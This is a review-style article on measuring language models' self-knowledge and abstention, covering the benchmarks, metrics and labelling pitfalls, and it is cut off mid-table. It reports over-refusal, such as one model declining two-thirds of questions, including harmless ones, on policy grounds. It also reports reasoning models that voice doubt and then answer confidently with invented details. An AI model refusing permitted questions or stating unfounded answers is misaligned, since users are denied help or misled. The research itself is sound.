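# Measuring whether a language model knows what it knows

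## What it means for a model to know what it knows

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked a factual question, it may give the right answer, give a wrong answer in the same confident tone, or say that it does not know. A model knows what it knows to the extent that it can tell the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. Researchers call this ability self-knowledge or, borrowing a term from psychology, metacognitive monitoring. A system that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer or decline to give one, where it would otherwise be likely to produce a plausible falsehood.

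*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two quantities that later work still uses. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability a model gives, before answering, that it will answer a question correctly. P(True) is the probability it gives that a proposed answer is correct.

### Answering, and telling which answers are right

A model can be less accurate than another and still have better knowledge of what it knows. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and flags exactly the other 60 as ones it can't answer. Its self-knowledge on those questions is perfect. A second model answers 90 correctly but expresses equal confidence in all 100, so it shows no self-knowledge, because its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

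Real models show the same separation between accuracy and self-knowledge, but less cleanly. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models on 524 items, most of which let the model keep or withdraw its answer after giving it. Cacioli then measured how much more often each model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth on this measure, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second on this measure. Less accurate models were not always better at this, since GPT-5.4 nano ranked near the bottom on both. Gemini 3 Flash kept at least 95% of its answers whether they were right or wrong, and DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers although nearly all of them were correct, so a user could not rely on either model's choices to decide which answers to trust. The battery ran once per model, and many of its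 items test attention or reasoning instead of recalled facts, so the exact ranks deserve little weight.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests only factual recall, gives a similar picture. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by the very small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, so a model that declined every question would score zero. LFM3-1.7B's low rate could therefore reflect a general readiness to decline as much as any sense of which facts it knows.

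Judging in advance may also differ from judging afterwards. In one of Cacioli's tasks, the model chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at withdrawing its wrong answers afterwards, yet it chose to answer directly on 98.6% of these items. Cacioli reads this as a sign that the two judgements are separate. But an accurate model could answer directly nearly every time and still have a good sense of its limits, because answering directly gives the highest expected credit whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.17, with a margin of error too wide to show whether the judgements are separate.

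### Four kinds of unknown

Researchers apply the word "unknown" to questions of four quite different kinds.

A question is unknown to a model if it has an answer that the model cannot produce. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S where a place called Benedict is located. The reference answer is Hubbard County, but the model's answers were Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

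Other questions have no known answer. SelfAware, a test set that *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes, includes questions on which science has reached no consensus and questions about the future. Still others cannot be answered as posed because they are ambiguous, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems that lack a necessary piece of information. A question may also concern something that does not exist, such as the birthplace of an invented novelist. All of these questions are unanswerable, meaning that no model, however well informed, can respond correctly except by pointing out the problem.

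Only a question that is unknown to the model owes its label to the model. If an evaluator swaps PaLM 2-S for a better-informed system, the question about Benedict may move from unknown to known, while the question about the invented novelist stays where it was. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) puts this formally. Let Q be the set of question-and-answer pairs that express a piece of knowledge, and let θ stand for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training has set. The knowledge is unknown to the model if P<sub>θ</sub>(a | q), the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, falls below a threshold for every pair in Q. It is unknown to everyone if Q is empty. The symbol θ appears only in the definition of what is unknown to the model. (In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024), "unanswerable" has a different sense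 and covers whatever a given model cannot answer under any phrasing.)

A model can be good at spotting defective questions and poor at spotting gaps in its own knowledge. Ren and colleagues told 18 models to label each question they could not answer, saying whether the question was defective or the model had reached its own limits. They scored each kind of label from 0 to 100, giving credit both for catching the right cases and for avoiding false alarms. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 for defective questions and 4.0 for its own limits, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. A test built only from defective questions would have overstated how well both models recognize what they don't know.

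Invented subjects may also be poor substitutes for real facts that a model has not learned. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using fake facts in their experiments because a model might treat them differently from real ones.

### The three parts of a test

To test self-knowledge, an evaluator labels each question as known or unknown to the model, obtains the model's own judgement of whether it knows the answer, and compares the two. Most such tests use factual recall because, as *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) explains, a model either knows a fact or does not, whereas a wrong answer to a harder problem may come from faulty reasoning or planning.

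Labelling usually starts with asking the question and checking the reply against an answer key. One reply is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random, with odds that depend on the model's probabilities and a setting called temperature. At temperatures near 0, sampling almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, it follows the model's own probabilities, and above 1, it picks unlikely tokens more often than those probabilities imply. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and used the fraction that were correct, called the sampled accuracy, to measure whether the model knew the answer.

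The simplest way to get the model's judgement is to ask for it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) pairs a direct question with a separate prompt that begins "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and accepts only yes or no. Evaluators can also let the model reply "I don't know", which counts as abstention, or ask it for a probability. Evaluators with access to the model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the network as it reads a question to predict whether the model will know the answer. Training the probe requires labelled examples, but the model doesn't have to generate any text.

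When the judgement is a number, comparison takes two main forms. The first is ranking, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen known question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three known questions get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The known question scores higher in five of the six known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, trained probes on 5,000 obscure facts for each of three models and got AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.95. A classifier given only the question's length reached at most 0.58.

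Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses two hypothetical models to show that a model can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and vice versa. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence of 88% is too high, but its AUROC is 1, so a user could rely on its confidence to separate all its right answers from its wrong ones.

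The same study measured AUROC for four real models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the measure of confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the least accurate model, Llama-3-8B-Base (48% correct), had the best AUROC (0.847), and the most accurate, Gemma-2-9B (63% correct), had the worst (0.760). On a second question set, the rankings by accuracy and AUROC were unrelated. Accuracy therefore cannot replace a direct measure of self-knowledge, though four models are too few to show that one tends to fall as the other rises.

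### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

When the model can only answer or abstain, each question falls into one of four cells. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) names the two errors. Over-abstention is declining a question the model could have answered, as when several models replied that the passenger capacity of a Singapore Airlines aircraft was unknown. Over-answering is giving a definite reply when the model should have abstained. The table applies these names to a made-up test of 100 questions, of which the evaluator has labelled 60 known and 40 unknown.

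| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled known (60) | Warranted answer: 54 | Over-abstention: 6 |
| Labelled unknown (40) | Over-answering: 12 | Correct abstention: 28 |

The model abstains on 28 of the 40 unknown questions, or 70%. Suppose someone reads the 12 replies in the over-answering cell and finds that 10 are correct, so the model knew those answers and the labels were wrong. Those 10 questions belong in the top row, which leaves 30 unknown questions with 28 abstentions. The true figure is therefore 93%, although the model's behavior is the same in both calculations.

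Labelling errors among the abstentions are harder to catch because there is no answer to check. If the model could have answered 5 of those 28 questions, the original 70% would fall to 23 of 35, or 66%, and over-abstention would rise from 6 of 60 to 11 of 65.

Even a correct reply does not prove that a label was wrong, since the model may have guessed. Kadavath and colleagues mention asking a model to name a composite number (one that is neither 1 nor prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picked at random would be right about three times in four.

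### Why every label is a choice

A better answer key would not remove the difficulty, because the key records facts about the world and the label is about what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues, who sort questions into four grades of knowledge, say that there is no ground truth about what a model knows. An evaluator can still check whether a set of labels predicts anything. After further training, Gekhman and colleagues' model correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions in the "unknown" grade, which suggests that most of those labels were sound. But a different prompt, decoding method or grader can reverse a label.

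A model may produce a fact in response to one prompt and miss it in response to another. When Gekhman and colleagues varied the worked examples placed before a question, PaLM 2-S sometimes named Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District in Belize and sometimes, correctly, Punta Gorda. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this variation with two definitions. A model *encodes* a fact if more than half of its sampled answers are right on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the text around the fact in Wikipedia. It *knows* the fact if more than half are right on every one of four ordinary questions, two that give the subject and ask for the object, and two that do the reverse. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, yet fail to recall 25–33% of them unless they first write out intermediate reasoning. Whether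 a model counts as knowing a fact therefore depends on the definition for a large share of facts.

Researchers who sample a model's answers must also choose how many correct samples to require. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits a model with latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 samples is correct. Aijaz and colleagues draw eight samples and label a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter are correct. A fact that a model gets right in 5% of its samples has a 92% chance of counting as known under the first rule and a 94% chance of being labelled unknown under the second.

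A person or program then has to decide which replies are correct. In an example from *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), strict matching rejects "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch because the answer key lists "Tuckahoe marble". In a pilot by Aijaz and colleagues, adding alternative names for the answers to the key raised the number of English questions labelled known from 6 to 30 out of 200.

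Grading errors can change how models rank, because they affect some models more than others. The grading program in the first versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly when the right name appeared inside a longer sentence. With that grading, Mistral-7B, a wordy model, had the best AUROC of the four models. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its AUROC fell to third place. The paper's original main finding, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, no longer held.

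## Question sets with the same labels for every model

An evaluator can give every model the same test by mixing ordinary questions that have published answers with questions that no model should be able to answer. Whoever builds the set labels the second kind "unknown" once, and that label applies to every model. The evaluator then doesn't have to sample each model's answers first to work out what it knows.

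### Questions that nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced SelfAware, an early set of this kind, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 apparently unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each question independently, and the set kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. In a sample of 100, 27 were matters of personal preference, 25 concerned topics without scientific consensus, 23 were philosophical, 15 asked about an imagined future, and 10 were mathematical problems with too many variables to have one answer.

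Yin and colleagues took the 2,337 answerable questions from three existing collections: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA. They used SimCSE, a program that scores how close two sentences are in meaning, to select the questions closest to the unanswerable ones.

SelfAware scores models by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of the questions a model flags as unanswerable that are unanswerable, and recall is the share of the unanswerable questions that it flags. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

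Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, asked crowd workers to write the unknown questions instead. The workers covered six categories (the future, unsolved problems, controversies, false assumptions, counterfactuals and ambiguity) and explained why each question had no known answer. The resulting dataset, KUQ, contains 3,437 of these questions and 3,447 known ones, which the team selected with SimCSE from the same three collections that SelfAware used.

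In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They grouped the datasets by the reason for abstaining: an unknown answer, a false premise, outdated information, subjectivity, missing context or unclear intent. They also made new unanswerable questions by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything except the final question.

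A fixed label can easily be wrong, as some of the material they rejected shows. They dropped one set of web searches because many of its supposedly unanswerable queries had answers. They also dropped KUQ's counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence, because speculating may be a better response than abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since replaced. Their main measure, recall, ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, where they had removed the patient's details from medical questions. Larger Llama models abstained no more reliably than smaller ones. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged which replies were abstentions, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The judge's prompt included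 the correct label for each question, which may have influenced its verdict in doubtful cases.

### Reasoning models abstain less

Reasoning models are further trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, often with a reward for correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were based on: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on the mathematics and science problems that this training targets. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite final answer, in some cases after making up information missing from the question. Allowing s1.1 more steps raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention.

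Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim, but later work points the same way. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions in six model families. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the answerable ones. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining, although four of the six families accounted for that result. The questions came partly from AbstentionBench, so the study mainly extends the test to more models rather than to new material. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) instead used instructions to robots that mention missing or ambiguous objects, and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels.

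These experiments use flawed questions, so they do not show that reasoning training makes a model worse at noticing which facts it has not learned.

### Questions about invented things

A question about an invented syndrome or festival can sound like any other factual question, whereas questions about philosophy or the distant future tend to sound unanswerable. Whoever writes such a question about an invented thing can also be fairly sure that no model has learned the answer.

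Jung and Gonen (2026) produced 62,411 invented concepts for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real names. They made technical terms by blending words and substituting the results into existing terms, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They named events, places and creative works by joining a common pattern to a more distinctive phrase, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human", a supposed conference. They then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared even once. The search eliminated 31,001 of 109,573 candidates (28%), so without it the set would have included many real names.

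Because the concepts don't exist, Jung and Gonen count any reply that does not abstain as a hallucination. The six models that took the full test hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether a concept exists and on 33.4% of questions about what it means. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall rate, 7.3%, and Gemma 3 12B had the highest, 73.3%. On a sample of invented terms, the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% as real when asked directly, but gave meanings for 42% when asked to explain them. A model's apparent self-knowledge therefore depends heavily on whether the question presupposes that the concept exists.

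Reasoning models also hallucinated more than most of the other models here, but more reasoning did not always increase hallucination. GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. However, the rates include only replies that finished within the length limit, and on several types of question, only about half or fewer of its medium-effort replies did.

Results also depend on how convincing the inventions are. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, models hallucinated slightly more often about invented names that closely resembled the real names they were based on, with a correlation of 0.21. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four model families about true facts, plausible inventions, obvious inventions and things nobody could know. The models stated the highest confidence for the plausible inventions. Their stated confidence predicted which answers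 were correct worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. Models are therefore likely to look better on a test with clumsy invented names than on one with convincing names.

A test made only of inventions would give full marks to a model that always abstained. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, therefore mixed 240 unknowns with 960 answerable questions from five public collections. The test has four zones. Zone A has 420 questions on relatively well-known subjects, and Zone B has 300 on less well-known ones. Zone C has 240 questions reworded to make them harder without changing the answer, for instance by first suggesting a wrong answer. Zone D holds the unknowns, which a program generated in three ways:

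- 96 questions concern an invented person, work, record or event, such as a mural in the civic hall of "Alderport".
- 84 combine plausible elements into a relation that no source supports, such as the award of a "Valewick Medal" to a particular radio series.
- 60 leave out information needed to choose one answer. One describes a museum note with two possible donors and asks who donated the collection.

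Reviewers assessed every Zone D item and searched public indexes for an answer. Meng and colleagues then gave nine models 1,080 of the 1,200 questions, including 213 from Zone D. The models could answer, abstain for lack of knowledge or refuse on policy grounds. The main score, reliability, is the share of all questions on which the model answered correctly (Zones A to C) or abstained (Zone D). The table gives the results for the five models with the highest reliability.

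| Model | Reliability | Correct answers, Zones A–C | Abstentions, Zone D | Abstentions, Zones A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.0% | 48.3% | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 54.0% | 44.2% | 93.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 34.3% | 100% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.2% | 27.7% | 80.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.5% | 41.4% | 11.3% | 0.1% |

If the models had been ranked on Zone D alone, Qwen3-8B would have come first because it abstained on every question there. But it also abstained on 36% of the answerable questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is not in the table, refused to answer 67% of all questions on policy grounds, including harmless questions. If Meng and colleagues had counted refusals as abstentions, they would have rewarded those refusals.

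Llama-3-8B's poor result on Zone D is due in large part to the prompt. The standard prompt tells the model to abstain "only when the answer is unknown or cannot be determined from the question". A shorter prompt begins by telling the model to answer "or explicitly abstain". Although the facts stored in the model had not changed, Llama-3-8B's abstentions on Zone D rose from 11% to 73% with the shorter prompt, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%. Qwen2.5-3B's reliability was almost the same under both prompts, so no single correction for wording would work for every model.

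### Answerable questions that the model cannot answer

Fixed labels record only whether a question has an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes this from whether a particular model will answer the question correctly. Yin and colleagues reasoned that models probably know the answers to SelfAware's answerable questions, because the answers are in Wikipedia and models train on Wikipedia. But GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of those questions correctly. Some of the misses may be grading errors, since grading depended on finding the reference answer in the reply, but a score that low makes the assumption hard to defend.

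The effect on a score can be large. A model with perfect self-knowledge that can answer 997 of SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, about the same share as GPT-4, would answer those 997 and abstain on everything else. It would flag all 1,032 unanswerable questions, but its other 1,340 abstentions would count as false alarms under the labels. Its precision would be 1,032 out of 2,372, or 44%, and its F1 score would be 61%. A model with the same factual knowledge that also flagged every unanswerable question, but gave confident wrong answers to those 1,340, would have an F1 score of 100%.

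Unchecked labels could also change the ranking in *Know2Guess*. Qwen3-8B abstained on 312 answerable questions, and the scoring counts each of these abstentions as a mistake. If Qwen3-8B could not have answered 156 of those questions, and each of those 156 abstentions earned as much credit as a right answer, it would overtake Qwen3.5-9B, even if Qwen3.5-9B received credit for all 49 of its own abstentions on answerable questions. It is quite possible that Qwen3-8B could not have answered that many, because it was wrong on 46% of the answerable questions it attempted, and the ones it declined were probably harder for it. An evaluator could check by making the model guess. Meng and colleagues had a prompt for this purpose but used it on only three other models.

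The mismatch grows as developers train models to recognize their own limits. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models more for abstaining than for a wrong answer, but less than for a right one. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, their most cautious model gave wrong answers on 8.9% of attempts, compared with 79.1% for a model rewarded only for right answers. Its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower, so it must have abstained on at least 73% of attempts. Because every AIME problem has an answer, a test with fixed labels would mark all those abstentions as wrong.

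Jung and Gonen partly defend the use of invented questions. They compared invented concepts with real ones, both rare (no more than 15 appearances in Dolma) and common (at least 500). They measured how often eight models abstained on four types of question about two kinds of concept, which gave 64 settings. Across these settings, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with rates on rare concepts and at 0.306 with rates on common ones.

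The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty, suggesting a typing error or asking for context. They compared the mix of types using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no types in common. The median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

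This is good evidence that invented names can show how readily a model abstains when a name is unfamiliar. It partly addresses Gekhman and colleagues' concern that models might treat fake facts differently from real ones. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because some models abstain more than others on almost anything, which would raise the correlation. That tendency should also raise the correlation with common concepts, but if models seldom abstain on those, their abstention rates may vary too little for the effect to show.

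More importantly, the comparison uses only abstention rates. A model may well know a term that appears 15 times in Dolma, and the correlation can't show whether the model abstained on the rare terms it didn't know and answered questions about the rare terms it did know.

The invented and rare concepts are not perfectly matched either. Two raters gave invented events and other entities an average specificity score of 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for rare real ones. A web search also suggested that 4.6% of a sample of the invented concepts existed, although removing them hardly changed the hallucination rates.

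### Wording that gives away the label

Mason and Anand give the example "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The question has an answer if the researcher and the study exist; otherwise, the right response is to abstain. The wording is the same either way, so nobody could work out the labels from it in a set made entirely of such questions.

*SQuAD 2.0* (2018) added 50,000 questions that their accompanying passages do not answer. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), an analysis by Yatskar found that many of these questions had distinctive features, such as jumbled names, that made them fairly easy to spot. Such features are called surface cues.

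A standard way to look for surface cues is to train a simple classifier on TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) scores, which are weighted counts of words or short strings of characters. In the basic form, a word's score in a question is the number of times it occurs multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of questions in the set and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in every question scores zero, because log 1 is 0, and rarer words get more weight. The classifier learns from labelled examples which scores go with which label. It has no store of facts, so if it can separate known from unknown questions, the wording must contain cues to the labels.

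Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran this check on samples of 600 questions from SelfAware and from KUQ. The AUROC was 0.94 on both. A classifier trained on either set had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.91 on the other. In both sets, the answerable questions come from trivia and reading-comprehension collections, while the unanswerable ones come from a separate source and differ in style. Matching the questions by meaning with SimCSE evidently did not remove the difference in wording.

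Amayuelas and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on KUQ, and its F1 score on SelfAware rose from 0.469 to 0.739. The model may have learned to recognize unanswerable questions in general, or it may only have learned to tell two styles of question apart, since a classifier based on word counts also carries over from KUQ to SelfAware.

Meng and colleagues ran a similar check on *Know2Guess*. They trained the classifier on the 120 development questions and tested it on the other 1,080. The AUROC was 0.98, even though no template for a Zone D question appeared in both groups. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" pointed to Zone D, and "is", "and" and "what" pointed to the answerable zones. At its default threshold, the classifier caught only 46% of the Zone D questions, with no false alarms. A lower threshold would have caught many more with few false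 alarms, so the 46% figure does not mean that the cues are weak.

These results show that a system with no factual knowledge could do well on all three sets, but not that language models succeed in the same way. The classifier learned from labelled examples, whereas a model answering the questions without such examples has not seen which words go with which label. The cues are therefore most worrying when researchers fine-tune a model or train a probe on part of a set and then test it on the rest.

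In some questions, the cue is also the reason to abstain. KUQ includes a question about which stock will perform best in ten years' time. The phrase "in 10 years" helps a classifier identify the label, but it is also why nobody knows the answer, so a model that abstains because of it is abstaining for the right reason. By contrast, many questions about observatories have answers, and the word "observatory" is associated with Zone D only because of the templates that Meng and colleagues used.

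In *Know2Guess*, Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of Zone D with the standard prompt, even though the cues were available to it. The classifier detected 31% of the invented people and events, 51% of the unsupported combinations and 62% of the questions with missing information. Qwen3.5-9B's abstentions rose in the same order, from 87% to 93% to 100%. Mistral, however, abstained on 98% of the invented people and events but only 85% of the unsupported combinations. Three categories provide only weak evidence, but this difference suggests that Mistral's abstentions did not depend on the same cues as the classifier.

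Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the effect of wording statistically. They trained probes on SelfAware using the activations of six models. They then subtracted the part of each activation that could be predicted from the question's TF-IDF scores and trained new probes on the remainder. The AUROC fell from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92. The probes also separated the questions that the TF-IDF classifier had got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.98 or more.

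The activations therefore contain information about the label that word counts miss. That information might not be about whether the question has an answer, since trivia questions and philosophical ones also differ in word order, tone and subject, and a probe could pick up those differences after the subtraction. Kamiński and colleagues say that the method reduces the problem without eliminating it. Their result also concerns internal activations, and a model whose activations carry such a signal may still fail to abstain when it should.

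A more reliable remedy is to build the set from minimal pairs, in which the answerable and unanswerable versions are almost identical. Kamiński and colleagues tested two such sets. In SUM, small edits turn answerable mathematics problems into unanswerable ones. In the other, based on MuSiQue, each question appears twice, once with the passages needed to answer it and once with a crucial passage replaced by a similar one that doesn't help. The TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue. The SUM score is below chance, probably because many test questions closely resembled a training question with the opposite label. Both sets test whether a model detects missing information in its input. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that a set with matched wording is still needed for questions that nobody can answer, like those in SelfAware and KUQ.

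## Splitting questions by the training cutoff date

A model cannot have learned who won an election that took place after its developer stopped collecting training data. Evaluators can therefore find questions that have answers a particular model has had no chance to learn. They choose a cutoff date and treat questions about later events as unknown to the model and questions about earlier events as candidates for the known group. Elections in 2022 and 2026 prompt similar questions, so a date split can also avoid some of the wording differences that reveal the labels in SelfAware and KUQ.

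*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, PUQA (Prior Unknown QA), built from 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023. Every question asks who wrote a paper with a given title, and none mentions a date. Yang and colleagues wanted a harder test than SelfAware and KUQ, whose unanswerable questions they considered relatively easy for models to recognize. They counted any reply without a phrase such as "not familiar with" as a hallucination, so they didn't need to check the names the model gave.

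Llama 2 Chat 13B never abstained on PUQA when asked the questions plainly, but it abstained on 28.9% of them when the prompt allowed it to decline. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 trivia questions, training it to apologize and decline those for which all ten of its sampled answers were wrong. The version that abstained most was also trained to state a percentage confidence in its other answers, and it declined 87.3% of the PUQA questions.

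To check for over-abstention, they had the model write simple questions on 22 topics, such as food, films and geography, and kept 1,000 that it answered correctly. The same fine-tuned version declined only 5.1% of these. This suggests that the model had learned to tell what it knew from what it didn't, but the two sets cover very different subjects. A model that declined every question about who wrote a paper would score perfectly on PUQA and lose little on the other set. Adding well-known older papers to PUQA would have shown whether the model could name the authors it knew.

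### Why the cutoff is not a single date

Developers often publish the date on which a model's training data ends, called the reported cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model's knowledge of events actually declines. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in a narrower sense. For a source that changes over time, such as Wikipedia, it is the date of the version that the model fits best.

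Cheng and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well a model fits a text. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>), where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gives the i-th token given the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A lower value means the text is closer to what the model learned in training. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, and averaged the perplexity of each page's first 512 tokens for each month. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

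Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity at that date. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its lowest perplexity was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes for such gaps:

- New web crawls contain old text. Much training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that appears in periodic releases. A 2023 release contains many copies of Wikipedia pages in versions going back to 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.
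- Developers remove duplicates imperfectly. Their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so an old version can appear many times. The developers of one Falcon model excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites remained. The model fitted versions from around January 2020 best, although its web data ran to February 2023.

Deliberately repeating training data can make a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times, and a version of the Pythia model trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

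A model with an early effective cutoff may still know later facts. RedPajama's training data included the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so the model may know some facts from 2022 even though it fits the 2019 text best. The problem is probably worst for facts that change, such as who runs a company, because old and new versions of the same page disagree. News articles change little after publication. When Cheng and colleagues used *New York Times* articles instead of Wikipedia pages, perplexity rose in early 2020 for models whose web data ended then, as expected from the reported dates.

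### Finding the effective cutoff from dated questions

Perplexity requires access to a model's token probabilities and shows only indirectly whether the model can answer questions. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the date at which a model stops answering correctly. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. They used DeepSeek-V3 to write about 8,400 candidate questions from the articles, checked each one by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week. They dropped questions that a model could answer without the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

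Every model received the same instruction to answer briefly, without speculating, and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. DeepSeek-V3 graded each reply against the reference answer, giving 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap and 2 for full agreement. On 500 questions, its grades agreed with those of two human annotators, with Cohen's kappas of 0.81 and 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

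The team put each model's scores in order of the events' dates and ran a changepoint algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which divides the sequence into segments that minimize the total misfit plus a fixed penalty for each break. Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, a segment's misfit is the sum of squared distances from its mean, and the penalty is 1. With no break, the mean is 1 and the misfit is 6. With a break in the middle, the means are 1.75 and 0.25, and the total misfit is 1.5. Adding the penalty gives 2.5, so the algorithm keeps the break. It rejects a second break, which would reduce the misfit by at most 0.25, less than the penalty. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose the number of breaks beforehand.

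The table shows the results for four models. Pęzik and colleagues use "refusals" for "I don't know" and evasive replies, which are abstentions in the sense used here.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Detected breaks | Mean score in each segment | Abstentions after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 95.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46.1% |
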